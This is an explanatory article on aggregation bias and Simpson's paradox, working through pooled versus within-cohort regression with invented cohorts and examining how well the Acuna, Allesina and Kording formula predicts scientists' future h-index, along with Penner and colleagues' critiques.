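# Aggregation bias in predicting track records: scientists' careers and AI benchmark scores

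## How mixing groups can make a prediction look better than it is

Aggregation bias is the error of applying a relation found in data from several groups to just one of those groups, where the relation is different. A predictor can track an outcome closely across a mixed population and still be nearly useless for telling which member of a single group will do better. The best-documented case about people is a formula published in 2012 to forecast a scientist's future h-index (the largest number h such that h of the scientist's papers have at least h citations each). The formula was less accurate when other researchers analysed careers of different ages separately. Developers and buyers of AI systems can make the same error when they use a model's average score over many tests to predict how it will do in one language, on one kind of task or for one group of users.

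A *cohort* is a group of people or models that share a stage or period, such as scientists three years into their careers or models released in the same months. A *pooled* figure is calculated from all the groups together, without regard to which group each case belongs to. Most of what follows is about how a pooled figure relates to the figures for the separate groups.

### Correlation, slope and R²

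Each case in a list has a predictor $x$ that we know now and an outcome $y$ that we learn later. The variance of $x$ is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation (SD), is in the same units as $x$ and is roughly how far a typical case lies from the mean.

Covariance extends this to two variables. For each case, multiply the distance of $x$ from its mean by the distance of $y$ from its mean, then average the products. Cases that are high on both variables, or low on both, push the covariance up. Cases that are high on one and low on the other push it down. Since the size of a covariance depends on the units, statisticians usually divide by the two standard deviations, and the result is the correlation:

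$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{SD_x \, SD_y}$$

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. At −1 or 1 the cases lie exactly on a straight line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation.

To turn this into a forecast, an analyst fits a line. The usual method, least squares, picks the line that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. Its slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor, or equivalently, in the form that Guilford Press' *Regression Primer* gives,

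$$b = r \, \frac{SD_y}{SD_x}$$

A slope of 0.2 means that cases one point higher on the predictor average 0.2 points higher on the outcome. Residuals are the differences between the actual and predicted outcomes, and their standard deviation is the typical error of the forecast.

R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictor accounts for, from 0 to 1. It equals one minus the variance of the residuals divided by the variance of the outcome. With a single predictor, this is the square of the correlation. An R² of 0.91 leaves 9% of the variation unexplained, and an R² of 0.04 leaves 96%.

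R² has a property that is easy to forget. Suppose a line has slope $b$ and its residuals have standard deviation $s$. Then

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(x)}{b^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(x) + s^2}$$

In this formula, R² depends on the spread of the predictor as well as on the slope and the error. The same line with the same typical error therefore has a higher R² when the cases vary widely on $x$ than when they have similar values of $x$. This makes an R² hard to interpret without knowing which cases were used to calculate it.

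### Associations that come from the mixing

In 1903 the statistician George Udny Yule showed in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* that mixing two records can produce an association that neither record contains. In his imaginary study of heredity, half of all fathers and half of all sons have some attribute, but only a tenth of mothers and a tenth of daughters have it. The attribute is not inherited, so a father who has it is no more likely than any other father to have a son with it, and the same is true of mothers and daughters.

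When the two records are combined in equal proportions, 30% of all parents have the attribute, and both parent and child have it in 13% of the pairs. So about 43% (13 in 30) of affected parents' children have the attribute, compared with 30% of all children. Yule called this "quite a large but illusory inheritance". It arises because affected parents are mostly fathers, and the record pairs fathers only with sons, who have the attribute more often than daughters whether or not their fathers have it.

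If two records of measured quantities each have zero correlation, pooling them always creates a spurious correlation unless at least one variable has the same mean in both. Yule credited Karl Pearson with working this out in 1899. Yule also noted that an experimenter can prevent the problem. In a trial of an antitoxin on patients of both sexes, for example, giving the drug to the same proportion of men and women is enough.

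The phenomenon is now named after Edward Simpson, who wrote a short paper about it in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) reproduces his numbers for 52 patients. Treated patients recover more often than untreated ones among both men (about 61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). When men and women are combined, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover, so the treatment looks worthless. This happens because men recover more often than women with or without treatment, and they make up most of the untreated group but only about a third of the treated one.

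In Simpson's own table, the association vanishes when the groups are mixed. *Simpson's reversal* here means the more surprising case, in which a relation has one sign in the pooled data and the opposite sign within the groups. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For the fall of 1973, according to Brookings' *When average isn't good enough*, the university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,351 female applicants. Within departments, the gap disappeared and in several cases favoured women, who had applied disproportionately to departments with low acceptance rates.

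Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give a simplified example with two faculties. One faculty admits 97% of women and 91% of men, and the other admits 33% of women and 20% of men. Yet the overall admission rate is higher for men, 84% to 78%, because 300 of the 1,000 women apply to the stricter faculty, compared with 100 of the 1,000 men.

Sources differ on how common full reversals are. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation by Pavlides and Perlman in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables showed one, and they find that number worrying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same work as a sign that reversals should be infrequent, but adds that its practical value depends on whether the sampling assumptions suit real data. They probably don't suit cohorts, because scientists at different career stages differ systematically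 in nearly everything that accumulates with time, and randomly generated tables have no such systematic differences.

A predictor can look too good even without a reversal. In 1987 Good and Mittal described a milder and more general pattern, the amalgamation paradox, in which the pooled association is stronger, or weaker, than the association in every one of the groups. This can happen in ordinary data because the pooled association is not necessarily an average of the group associations.

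### Robinson and the ecological fallacy

In the first half of the twentieth century, sociologists often had figures for areas but not for the people living in them, so they correlated the area figures. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used the 1930 United States census to test how well this worked.

Among people aged ten and over, about 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with about 3% of the native-born. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was therefore positive, at +0.118. But when Robinson correlated the percentage of foreign-born residents with the percentage of illiterates, the correlation was −0.526 across the 48 states and −0.619 across the nine census divisions. Areas with more immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy rates, even though immigrants themselves were more often illiterate.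 This could happen if immigrants tended to live where the native-born were especially likely to be literate.

The *ecological fallacy* is inferring how individuals behave from a correlation between groups. The inference can be badly wrong even when the individual and group correlations have the same sign. Robinson also correlated race with illiteracy, and found 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for census divisions. The correlation grew as Robinson sorted the same population into larger groups.

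The fallacy can also occur in politics. In *Introduction to Multilevel Analysis*, Snijders (2009) describes a finding by Andrew Gelman and colleagues that richer American states vote more Democratic while richer individuals vote more Republican. A campaign that assumed the state-level pattern held for individual voters would canvass the wrong people.

Robinson's sociologists had only group averages. People who forecast careers or model performance usually have data on individual cases, but they still face the same danger because each individual's score is partly the average of that individual's group.

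### Splitting the covariance in two

Write a case's distance from the overall mean as two steps: from the case to its group's mean, and from there to the overall mean. For case $i$ in group $g$,

$$x_{ig} - \bar{x} = (x_{ig} - \bar{x}_g) + (\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})$$

and likewise for $y$. Multiply the expression for $x$ by the expression for $y$ and average over all cases. This gives four products. Two of them combine a distance inside the group with the distance of the group's mean from the overall mean, and both average out to zero, because the distances inside any group sum to zero while the group's own distance is the same for all its members. What remains is

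$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{pooled}} = \mathrm{Cov}_W + \mathrm{Cov}_B$$

where $W$ stands for within groups and $B$ for between groups. The between-group part is the covariance of the group means, each counted as many times as the group has members. The variance of the predictor splits the same way, $\mathrm{Var}_{\text{pooled}} = \mathrm{Var}_W + \mathrm{Var}_B$. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) puts the same fact in pictures, by drawing each covariance as an ellipse: the ellipse for the whole sample is a blend of the average ellipse within groups and the ellipse of the group means.

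Let η² (eta squared) be the share of the predictor's variance that lies between groups, $\mathrm{Var}_B / \mathrm{Var}_{\text{pooled}}$. The *within-group slope* $b_W = \mathrm{Cov}_W / \mathrm{Var}_W$ is how much the outcome changes with the predictor among members of the same group. The *between-group slope* $b_B = \mathrm{Cov}_B / \mathrm{Var}_B$ is how much the group averages of the outcome change with the group averages of the predictor. Then

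$$b_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_W + \mathrm{Cov}_B}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{pooled}}} = \frac{b_W \mathrm{Var}_W + b_B \mathrm{Var}_B}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{pooled}}} = (1-\eta^2)\, b_W + \eta^2\, b_B$$

So the pooled slope is a weighted average of the two slopes, and the weights depend only on how the predictor is distributed, not on which slope matters for the decision. If the slope varies from group to group, $b_W$ is also an average, and larger groups and groups where the predictor varies more get more weight.

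Yule's heredity example can be used to check the formula. With the attribute scored as 1 or 0, the parents' scores have an overall variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The two group means, 0.5 and 0.1, have a variance of 0.04, so η² is 0.19. The within-group slope is 0 because the attribute isn't inherited, and the between-group slope is 1 because children have the same mean as parents in each group. The formula therefore gives a pooled slope of 0.19. By direct count, 43% of the children of affected parents have the attribute, compared with 24% of the children of other parents, which is the same 19-point gap.

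Correlations obey a similar rule, which is Robinson's equation rearranged:

$$r = \eta_x \eta_y \, r_B + \sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)} \; r_W$$

Here $\eta_x^2$ and $\eta_y^2$ are the shares of variance in the predictor and the outcome that lie between groups. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) gives the exact condition for a reversal, which is that $r_B$ and $r_W$ have opposite signs and the between-group term is larger in magnitude than the within-group term. In one of its illustrations, the correlation is +0.63 within groups and −1.00 between the group means. About three quarters of the variance of each variable lies between groups, so the correlation over all cases is −0.60. A strong correlation between group means may also go with a weak one across individuals. In another illustration, the group means have a correlation of +0.99, but only 13% of the variance of one variable and 6%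 of the other lies between groups. The overall correlation is therefore just +0.21, not far from the +0.14 within groups.

Mixing groups can also hide a relation that exists in real data. Snijders describes data on 260 bank employees in 31 work groups, comparing how much control they have over their jobs with how many psychological health symptoms they report. The correlation is −0.05 across all employees, −0.19 within groups, and +0.31 between the group means. The overall correlation is close to zero because the two opposite relations nearly cancel.

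Groups of four to fifteen people, like those in the bank, differ in their averages partly by luck, so the differences between observed means include some within-group variation. When Snijders corrects for this, the estimated correlation between groups rises from 0.31 to 0.67. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) explains that in regressions with several variables, the weights depend on the variation a variable has left after the analyst removes what the other variables account for. Irrelevant variation can therefore shift the weights, and so change the pooled slope, even when the underlying relations stay the same.

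### Three cohorts

An invented example shows how much the pooled and within-group figures can differ. Three cohorts of equal size have predictor means of 5, 15 and 25 and outcome means of 10, 20 and 30. Within each cohort, the predictor has a standard deviation of 2, the slope of the outcome on the predictor is 0.2, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 2.

The cohort means of the predictor lie 10 below, 0 above and 10 above the overall mean of 15, so the between-group variance is (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or 66.7. The within-group variance is 2² = 4. That makes 70.7 in all, and η² is 66.7/70.7, about 0.94. From one cohort to the next, the outcome mean rises by 10 whenever the predictor mean rises by 10, so the between-group slope is 1. The pooled slope is

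$$0.057 \times 0.2 + 0.943 \times 1 \approx 0.95$$

The within-group slope, which is what anyone comparing two members of a cohort needs, has a weight of less than 6%.

The pooled covariance is 66.7 + 0.2 × 4 = 67.5. The variance of the outcome is 66.7 between cohorts plus 4.16 within them (0.2² × 4 from the predictor and 4 from the residuals), or 70.8. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the product of the predictor's and outcome's variances gives a pooled R² of about 0.91. Within a cohort, R² is 0.8² / (4 × 4.16), or about 0.04.

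The pooled line has an R² of 0.91, but it overstates differences within a cohort. If two members of the same cohort differ by 4 points on the predictor, the line predicts that the higher scorer will end up 3.8 points ahead. The true expected lead is 0.8 points, with a typical error of 2 points for each member. If the scores are normally distributed, picking the higher scorer from a random pair in the same cohort identifies the one with the better outcome about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

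Here the pooled line predicts worse than ignoring the predictor and always guessing the cohort's average outcome. Its typical error is about 2.5, compared with about 2.04 for guessing the average. The line's error is larger because using it means treating every small difference within a cohort as if it were a step towards the next cohort.

If the within-cohort slope changes from 0.2 to −0.2 and everything else stays the same, higher scorers in every cohort now tend to do worse. Yet the pooled slope only falls from 0.95 to 0.93, and the pooled R² is still about 0.87. This is a full Simpson's reversal, and a reader who saw only the pooled figures would have no reason to suspect it. With these cohort means and this spread, the pooled slope would turn negative only if the within-cohort slope fell below −16.

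### When a lower R² is harmless

A predictor's R² can fall sharply inside groups without the predictor being a bad one. Suppose the cohorts stay where they are, but a single line of slope 1 holds for everybody, so that the outcome is the predictor plus 5, with residuals of standard deviation 2. The pooled R² is 70.7/74.7, about 0.95. Within a cohort, the predictor and the residuals each contribute a variance of 4, so R² is 0.50.

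The correlation drops a lot even though the line is exactly right in all three cohorts and its typical error is 2 both in the pooled data and within each cohort. It drops because members of one cohort differ much less on the predictor than the whole population does, so the same error is larger relative to those differences. This fall in correlation among cases that differ little on the predictor is called *range restriction*. Researchers who validate admission tests encounter it so often that they have a standard correction for it.

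A lower R² within groups therefore shows that the members of a group are harder to rank, not that the line is wrong. Again assuming bell curves, the higher scorer has the better outcome in 75% of random pairs from the same cohort and in about 99% of pairs from neighbouring cohorts. An employer who uses scores to choose between two candidates from the same cohort would therefore pick the better one 75% of the time, even if the line is correct.

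### Four ways the groups can differ from the pool

The R² within a group can be lower than the pooled R² for any of four reasons, which call for different responses.

With *range restriction* only, the group follows the same line as the pool. Forecasts are as accurate in points as before, and there is no aggregation bias.

With a *different intercept*, the group's line runs parallel to the pooled line but higher or lower, so the forecast is off by the same amount for every member. Comparisons between members are still sound, but anyone who applies a fixed threshold to the forecasts will pass or fail too many members.

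When a group has a *different slope*, its line is flatter or steeper than the pooled line but tilts the same way. The higher scorer is still likely to do better, but the pooled line gives the wrong margin. If the group's line is flatter, people who rely on the pooled line will give too much weight to small differences in score.

With a *reversed slope*, the higher scorer is the worse bet, and using the predictor inside the group does active harm.

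The three cohorts can illustrate all four. For the different intercept, every cohort has a slope of 1, but the middle cohort's line is 3 points below the line the outer two share. The typical error is the square root of the average squared miss over all three cohorts.

| | Slope within cohorts | Pooled slope | Pooled R² | R² within cohorts | Typical error of the pooled line | Typical error of guessing the cohort average |
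|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range restriction only | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Different intercept | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Different slope | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Reversed slope | −0.2 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The pooled R² is nearly the same for a predictor that works well in every cohort and one that gets the direction wrong in all of them. The last two columns distinguish them better. The pooled line adds information beyond the cohort label where it predicts better than the cohort average. Where it predicts worse, people would do better to ignore the score and use only the cohort label.

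Differences between groups' intercepts can distort the pooled slope. In the example with a slope of 0.2, the three cohorts have parallel lines, with intercepts of 9, 17 and 25. The pooled line is so steep because cohorts with higher averages on the predictor also have higher intercepts. The pooled slope can therefore be wrong for every cohort even when their lines are parallel. Intercepts don't distort the pooled slope only if they are unrelated to the groups' averages on the predictor, as in the second row of the table.

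### When the pooled line fails

Subtracting the within-group slope from both sides of the slope formula gives a compact expression for the damage:

$$b_{\text{pooled}} - b_W = \eta^2 \, (b_B - b_W)$$

The pooled slope is more misleading about the relationship within groups when the predictor varies more between groups and when the between-group slope differs more from the within-group slope. A good pooled fit is therefore likely to hide a bad forecast within groups when both differences are large.

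Mixing groups makes a prediction look better than it is only if the groups differ in both their average predictor and their average outcome. If they all have the same mean on the predictor, η² is zero and the pooled slope equals the within-group slope. If they differ on the predictor but have the same average outcome, mixing them makes the predictor look worse than it is. For example, if all three cohorts have a mean outcome of 20 and a slope of 1 within each, the pooled R² is about 0.03, while the R² within cohorts is 0.50. Mixing can therefore also lead people to discard a useful predictor. This mistake probably gets less attention because people rarely publish formulas that didn't work.

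Mixing groups usually causes severe distortion only when most of the predictor's variance lies between the groups. Snijders's second data set, of 1,059 researchers in 47 internet discussion groups, compares how far researchers saw their group as a close community with how far they saw it as expecting members to answer questions. The correlation was 0.61 between group means and 0.26 within groups. But only about 13% of the variance in the sense of community lay between groups, and the pooled correlation was 0.33, a mild exaggeration. A smaller share of variance between groups can still cause severe distortion if the between-group and within-group slopes differ enough.

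Aggregation bias requires the within-group and between-group slopes to differ. If they are the same, a lower R² within groups reflects range restriction, and the same line still holds. Pooled data without group labels cannot show whether the slopes differ, because many combinations of within-group and between-group slopes give the same pooled slope. Similarly, Robinson's percentages for areas were compatible with many different correlations among individuals.

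Finally, people usually need help choosing between members of the same group. A hiring committee compares applicants at the same career stage, and a company choosing an AI model usually compares the handful released in the past few months. The between-group differences that produced the high R² are mostly absent among such candidates. The pooled line in the three-cohort example is excellent for choosing between a member of the lowest cohort and a member of the highest, even when the slope inside each cohort is negative, but people rarely need help with that choice. Whether to act on the pooled or the split figures also depends on what causes what.

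## Predicting a scientist's future h-index

A scientist whose five papers have 40, 12, 6, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3, because at least three of the papers have 3 or more citations each, but fewer than four have 4 or more. The index would still be 3 if the first paper had 4,000 citations, so a scientist has to keep writing papers that other people cite to reach a high index. The physicist Jorge Hirsch introduced the h-index in 2005, and argued in *Does the h-index have predictive power?* (2007) that it predicts later achievement better than total citations, citations per paper or the number of papers do.

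### A formula with five inputs

In September 2012, Acuna, Allesina and Kording published a formula in *Nature* that forecasts a scientist's h-index. It uses five numbers from a CV: the current h-index ($h$), the number of papers ($n$), the years since the first paper ($t$, or career age), the number of different journals the scientist has published in ($j$), and the number of papers in five leading journals ($q$). For neuroscientists, these journals are *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

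The formula has a separate set of weights for each horizon from one to ten years. Acuna supplied them for a free software package, where the file *R/predict.r* lists them. For five years ahead the forecast is

$$\hat{h}(t+5) = 3.997 + 0.858\,h + 1.578\sqrt{n} - 0.345\,t + 0.063\,j + 0.198\,q$$

For example, a neuroscientist might be seven years into a career, with an h-index of 10 and 25 papers in 12 journals, including two papers in the leading five journals. The formula predicts an h-index of about 19 in five years and, with the ten-year weights, about 25 in ten years.

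Career age has a negative weight because, of two scientists with the same record, the one who built it faster will probably reach a higher h-index. The other weights change a lot with the horizon. One year ahead, the current h-index has a weight of 0.967 and the other factors hardly matter. Ten years ahead, its weight is 0.478, and each paper in a leading journal adds 0.82 to the predicted h-index, compared with 0.03 at one year.

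The data covered 3,293 scientists, of whom 3,085 were neuroscientists and the rest worked on fruit flies or evolution. According to the blog post *Predicting h-index*, R² for the neuroscientists was 0.92 one year ahead, 0.67 five years ahead and 0.48 ten years ahead. The team also put a calculator online. Its page said the equations were for people with an h-index of at least 5 who had published their first article between 5 and 12 years earlier.

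Northwestern University's announcement, *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012), was less restrained. It opened with a medical school committee deciding whether to hire a promising young neuroscientist, and said the formula was more than twice as accurate as the h-index for researchers in the life sciences. Kording suggested using it in hiring, tenure and funding decisions, as a complement to peer review. People used it on themselves and others. One reader of the blog post had tried the calculator as a new assistant professor. In January 2025 he returned to forecast the h-index of a graduate from his research group, but the link was dead.

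### Splitting the careers by age

Mixing career ages can still distort a formula that includes career age. The age term raises or lowers the forecast by the same amount for everyone at a given stage, so the intercept can differ between stages, but the weights on the other four inputs are the same for a scientist in year 3 as for one in year 15. When a sample mixes career ages, part of the formula's R² also comes from the fact that people who have published for fifteen years have higher h-indices than people who have published for three, which every committee already knows.

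In *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact*, Penner, Petersen and colleagues (2013) tested the formula on 100 assistant professors of physics, two from each of the top 50 departments in the United States. When they pooled all career years, the formula predicted respectably well up to six years ahead. R² was much lower when they analysed the first, second and third career years separately. They concluded that the formula's predictive power "arises largely because all the career-age cohorts are combined". They also found the same drop in R² in the early careers of 200 highly cited physicists.

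This was a hard test of the formula because the professors were physicists and their first three career years fall outside the range given on the calculator's page. However, committees make many of their decisions about people at roughly this stage. The study also noted that Italy's national tenure competition already used a modified h-index, so committees could plausibly come to rely on such numbers.

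Later that year, the team published a larger study, *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* (Penner, Pan and colleagues, 2013). It used 762 careers, from 476 physicists, 236 biologists and 50 mathematicians. The sample included 200 prominent physicists, with an average h-index of 56, and 100 prominent cell biologists, with an average of 97. It also included much younger scientists, among them 100 assistant professors, with an average of 15, and a group of graphene researchers, with an average of 12.

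With all career ages mixed, the formula had an R² of 0.75 for the prominent physicists and 0.76 for the prominent biologists, even when predicting fifteen years ahead. The team then fitted a separate line for each career age. For predictions ten years ahead, R² was 0.63 for biologists in their third year and 0.73 for those in their fifth.

Because these horizons differ, the comparison understates how much lower R² is for the young cohorts. Forecasts usually get worse with distance, so the mixed R² for biologists at ten years is presumably at least 0.76. On that assumption, splitting by age lowers R² by at least 0.13 in year 3 and at least 0.03 in year 5. The year 3 drop is a real loss, but an R² of 0.63 is still high, and the year 5 drop could be small. These figures give no reason to think that a biologist's early record is useless for predicting the later h-index.

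The weights changed too. In the mixed data, the current h-index mattered most and papers in top journals mattered little. At career ages 3 and 7, the h-index still had the largest weight, but papers in top journals came close, especially for biologists. The weights also differed between the 100 most-cited physicists and 100 other prolific physicists. Penner and colleagues concluded that one regression shouldn't be used for all career ages.

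This is a different slope, one of the four ways a group can differ from the pool. Each input still predicts in the same direction, so there is no evidence of a reversal, but a committee that used the mixed weights on third-year biologists would give too little credit for a paper in *Nature*. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the study compares standardised weights. A standardised weight is the slope multiplied by the spread of the input and divided by the spread of the outcome, so it can change between cohorts when the slope doesn't. The study gives R² and weights but not the size of the errors. It would help to know how many points the mixed formula misses by in each cohort, compared with a line fitted to that cohort.

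### An index that never falls

Penner and colleagues found a second flaw, separate from mixing ages. A scientist's h-index can't fall, so its future value includes its present one. In Nature News' *Divinations of academic success may be flawed* (2013), Raj Pan, one of the team, compared this to measuring a growing child. The child's height this year will correlate with last year's even if someone predicts the growth in between badly.

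To see how large this effect is, suppose that careers are pure chance. Every year each scientist's h-index rises by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. After $t$ years the index is the sum of $t$ such gains, and since the variances of independent quantities add, its variance is $t\sigma^2$. After another $\Delta t$ years the variance is $(t+\Delta t)\sigma^2$.

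The later index is the earlier one plus gains that have nothing to do with it. The covariance between the two is therefore just the variance of the earlier index, $t\sigma^2$, and the correlation is

$$r = \frac{t\sigma^2}{\sqrt{t\sigma^2\,(t+\Delta t)\,\sigma^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{t}{t+\Delta t}}$$

Squaring the correlation gives an R² of $t/(t+\Delta t)$. For predictions ten years ahead, that is 3/13, or about 0.23, for scientists in year 3, and 15/25, or 0.60, for scientists in year 15. No scientist in this world is better than another, yet the formula seems to work, and much better for scientists later in their careers.

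Older careers are as hard to forecast as younger ones. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the earlier index, which is 1 at every age, and the typical error, $\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}$, doesn't depend on age either. R² is higher in year 15 than in year 3 only because the scientists' indices have had longer to diverge, so the same error is smaller relative to the differences between them. A lower R² among young scientists can therefore come from range restriction and is not in itself evidence of aggregation bias.

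Mixing career ages raises R² further. Suppose that yearly gains have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a sample contains equal numbers of scientists in each career year from 1 to 15. The variance of the current index averages 8 within career years, because each year adds 1 and the average career age is 8. Differences between career years add 18.7, the variance of the numbers 1 to 15, for a total of 26.7. Ten more years of random gains add an unpredictable 10, so R² is 26.7/36.7, or 0.73.

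| Scientists in the sample | SD of current h-index | Typical error ten years ahead | R² for the future h-index | R² for the ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 only | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Year 8 only | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Year 15 only | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Years 1 to 15 mixed | 5.2 | 3.2 | 0.73 | 0 |

Accumulation accounts for the R² within each single year, and pooling the years raises it to 0.73, which is higher than in any one of them. The two effects are easy to confuse because both raise R² without improving the forecast. Splitting the sample by career age removes only the effect of pooling.

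Pooling probably raised R² less in Acuna's sample than in Penner's, because Acuna's covered a narrower range of career ages. With the same invented gains, pooling career years 5 to 12 gives an R² of 0.58, compared with 0.33 to 0.55 within single years.

If h-indices grew purely by chance and the scores were normally distributed, the third-year scientist with the higher h-index of two would still be ahead ten years later about 66% of the time, but would gain more in those ten years only half of the time. The h-index would therefore seem to help a department choose whom to hire, but the department would only be selecting for a lead that the candidate already had on arrival.

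At a ten-year horizon, random gains would give an R² of 0.23 in year 3 and 0.33 in year 5, but the values for the prominent biologists were 0.63 and 0.73. Some biologists' h-indices must have kept rising faster than others', so simple accumulation can't be the whole explanation. The differences in growth might come from talent, but they might also come from large laboratories, fields where everyone cites a lot, or early papers that keep collecting citations.

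### Synthetic careers

Penner and colleagues also checked the argument with null models, which are artificial data that keep some features of the real data and scramble the rest. For the first model, they pooled every one-year rise in the physicists' h-indices, 98% of which were smaller than 5, and built artificial careers by drawing yearly rises at random from the pool. They then used a straight line to predict the future index from the current one. R² was far higher than for the full formula on real careers.

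Random careers are easier to predict than real ones, probably because real scientists' h-indices rise at different rates. In the artificial data, everyone has the same expected rise, so a forecast of the average rise is never very wrong. The line also had no term for career age, so mixing ages probably helped to raise this R².

For the second null model, the team kept the number of papers that each physicist had published in each career year but shuffled the papers at random within each career year, so a paper from one physicist's fourth year could go to anyone who had published in their fourth year. R² was also high for the 40,000 artificial careers made this way. This result is a little less damaging to the formula than the first. Shuffling removes differences in the quality of people's papers, but some people still publish much more than others, which is a good reason to expect them to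 have a higher h-index.

The team made the same point with stock market indices from five countries between 1997 and 2012. An index's level correlates strongly with its level 100 days earlier, but the correlation between returns, which investors want to predict, fades quickly.

A high R² for the future h-index doesn't show how much luck matters, because the first set of artificial careers consisted only of luck and was more predictable than real careers. This undercuts a conclusion that people drew from the formula in 2012. Northwestern University said the ability to predict success showed that important discoveries come from "ongoing hard work, not random luck". Acuna and colleagues more mildly took comfort from the predictability of h-index paths, because it meant that bad luck such as an unfair rejection averages out over time (quoted in The Transmitter's *Crystal ball*, 2012).

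### Predicting the gain

The obvious remedy is to predict how much the h-index will rise. R² is then zero if gains are pure chance, as in the last column of the table. Penner and colleagues predicted the gain from the same inputs, with a separate regression for each career age, so neither pooling nor accumulation could inflate R². It was much lower than before. It was highest for the prominent biologists and mathematicians, and much lower for the assistant professors, young biologists and graphene researchers, who are closer to the people committees assess.

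Except in the first two career years, R² for the gain was not steadily lower for scientists at earlier career stages. This suggests that young scientists' careers looked less predictable in the earlier figures largely because these scientists hadn't had time to accumulate different totals.

A least-squares formula makes equivalent forecasts whether it predicts the future h-index or the gain over the current one. Switching to the gain subtracts the current h-index from both sides, which lowers the weight on the current index by 1 and leaves every error unchanged. The R² is lower for gains because gains vary less than future h-indices, so the same errors are larger relative to that variation. A university that wants to know whose h-index will be higher in ten years can use the R² for the future h-index, but one that wants to know who will achieve more after being hired needs the R² for gains.

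Subtracting the current h-index changes its ten-year weight in Acuna's formula from 0.478 to −0.522. If two neuroscientists have the same career age, number of papers, number of journals and number of papers in leading journals, but one has an h-index of 12 and the other 10, the formula predicts that the first will gain about one point less over the next decade. This shows how much of the weight on the h-index reflects points that a scientist already has. It doesn't mean that scientists with higher h-indices gain less in general, because they usually have more papers too.

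Most real uses of these forecasts involve ranking researchers, so Penner's team suggested judging future models by the accuracy of their rankings instead of by R². They also wanted each ranking to include a measure of confidence.

### Papers not yet written

Even the gain in an h-index is partly due to past work. Suppose that a scientist has an h-index of 10 and several more papers with eight or nine citations each. The index will probably go up even if they publish nothing more. Schreiber (2013), in *How relevant is the predictive power of the h-index?*, found that the growth of the index often depends for a long time on citations to rather old publications, which makes it hard to use for predicting future output.

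*Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact* (Mazloumian, 2012) predicted citations to a scientist's existing papers separately from citations to their future papers. It used data on about 2 million papers and ten common indicators, including the h-index, total citations and citations per paper. The best single predictor was the number of citations a scientist was receiving per year at the time of the forecast, and the other nine added little to it. Together, the ten indicators accurately predicted future citations to papers already in print, but they explained very little of the variation in citations to papers not yet published, at any horizon. Mazloumian concluded that committees should give little weight to citation indicators when they assess academic potential.

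Penner and colleagues cited this result in their first study to support their own doubts, but partly disagreed with it after testing it in their second. They divided each career into years 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15, and for each period counted only the papers published in it and the citations those papers received before it ended, so nothing carried over from one period to the next. For prominent physicists, they found low but statistically significant correlations between neighbouring periods in papers, citations and an h-index calculated for each period alone. The middle and late periods were slightly more strongly correlated than the early and middle ones. For the younger groups, the correlations were much smaller.

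They thought the disagreement might come from their sample of prominent physicists, which excluded everyone who did weak work and left science. They believed the results for such a successful group set an upper limit on how predictable careers in general can be. This is plausible but not certain, because choosing only successful people also narrows the differences between them, which usually lowers correlations. The team also objected that Mazloumian had mixed scientists of different career ages.

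The two studies still agree that a scientist's record predicts citations to the papers already on it much better than citations to the scientist's later papers. Penner's team argued that this matters for hiring because, if two candidates will reach the same h-index, the better hire is the one whose index will rise through work done in the new job.

A small study of actual junior faculty points the same way. *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research* compared the h-indices of successful and unsuccessful researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno, between 2000 and 2014, measured at the start of a proposed period of funding. The averages were 12.00 and 10.65, with standard errors of 1.28 and 1.27, so the difference was not significant. If anything, researchers in the middle of the range did best. But the standard errors are large enough that the true difference could be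 anything from about 2 points in favour of the unsuccessful group to about 5 in favour of the successful one. The h-index didn't separate the two groups sharply, but a sample like this can't show that the index is uninformative.

### Acuna's reply and a simpler rule

When the second Penner study came out, Nature News reported that Acuna accepted the criticism but defended the formula. He said the question had been whether its five inputs predict the future h-index better than the current h-index alone, which people were already using, and that they do. He had meant the formula as a framework that others could adapt to groups other than the mid-career neuroscientists in his data, never as a universal formula. He also thought a simple equation fed with objective data could help avoid subjective bias in decisions about jobs and funding.

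The first defence is partly right. Accumulation raises R² for the current h-index just as it does for the full formula, so comparing the two on the same people is fairer than reading either R² alone. But in a sample of mixed career ages, a formula that includes career age can beat one that doesn't simply by separating older scientists from younger ones. A committee would want to see the formula beat the h-index among people of the same career age. The second defence is also fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise in a press release to predict a young scientist's success up to ten years ahead.

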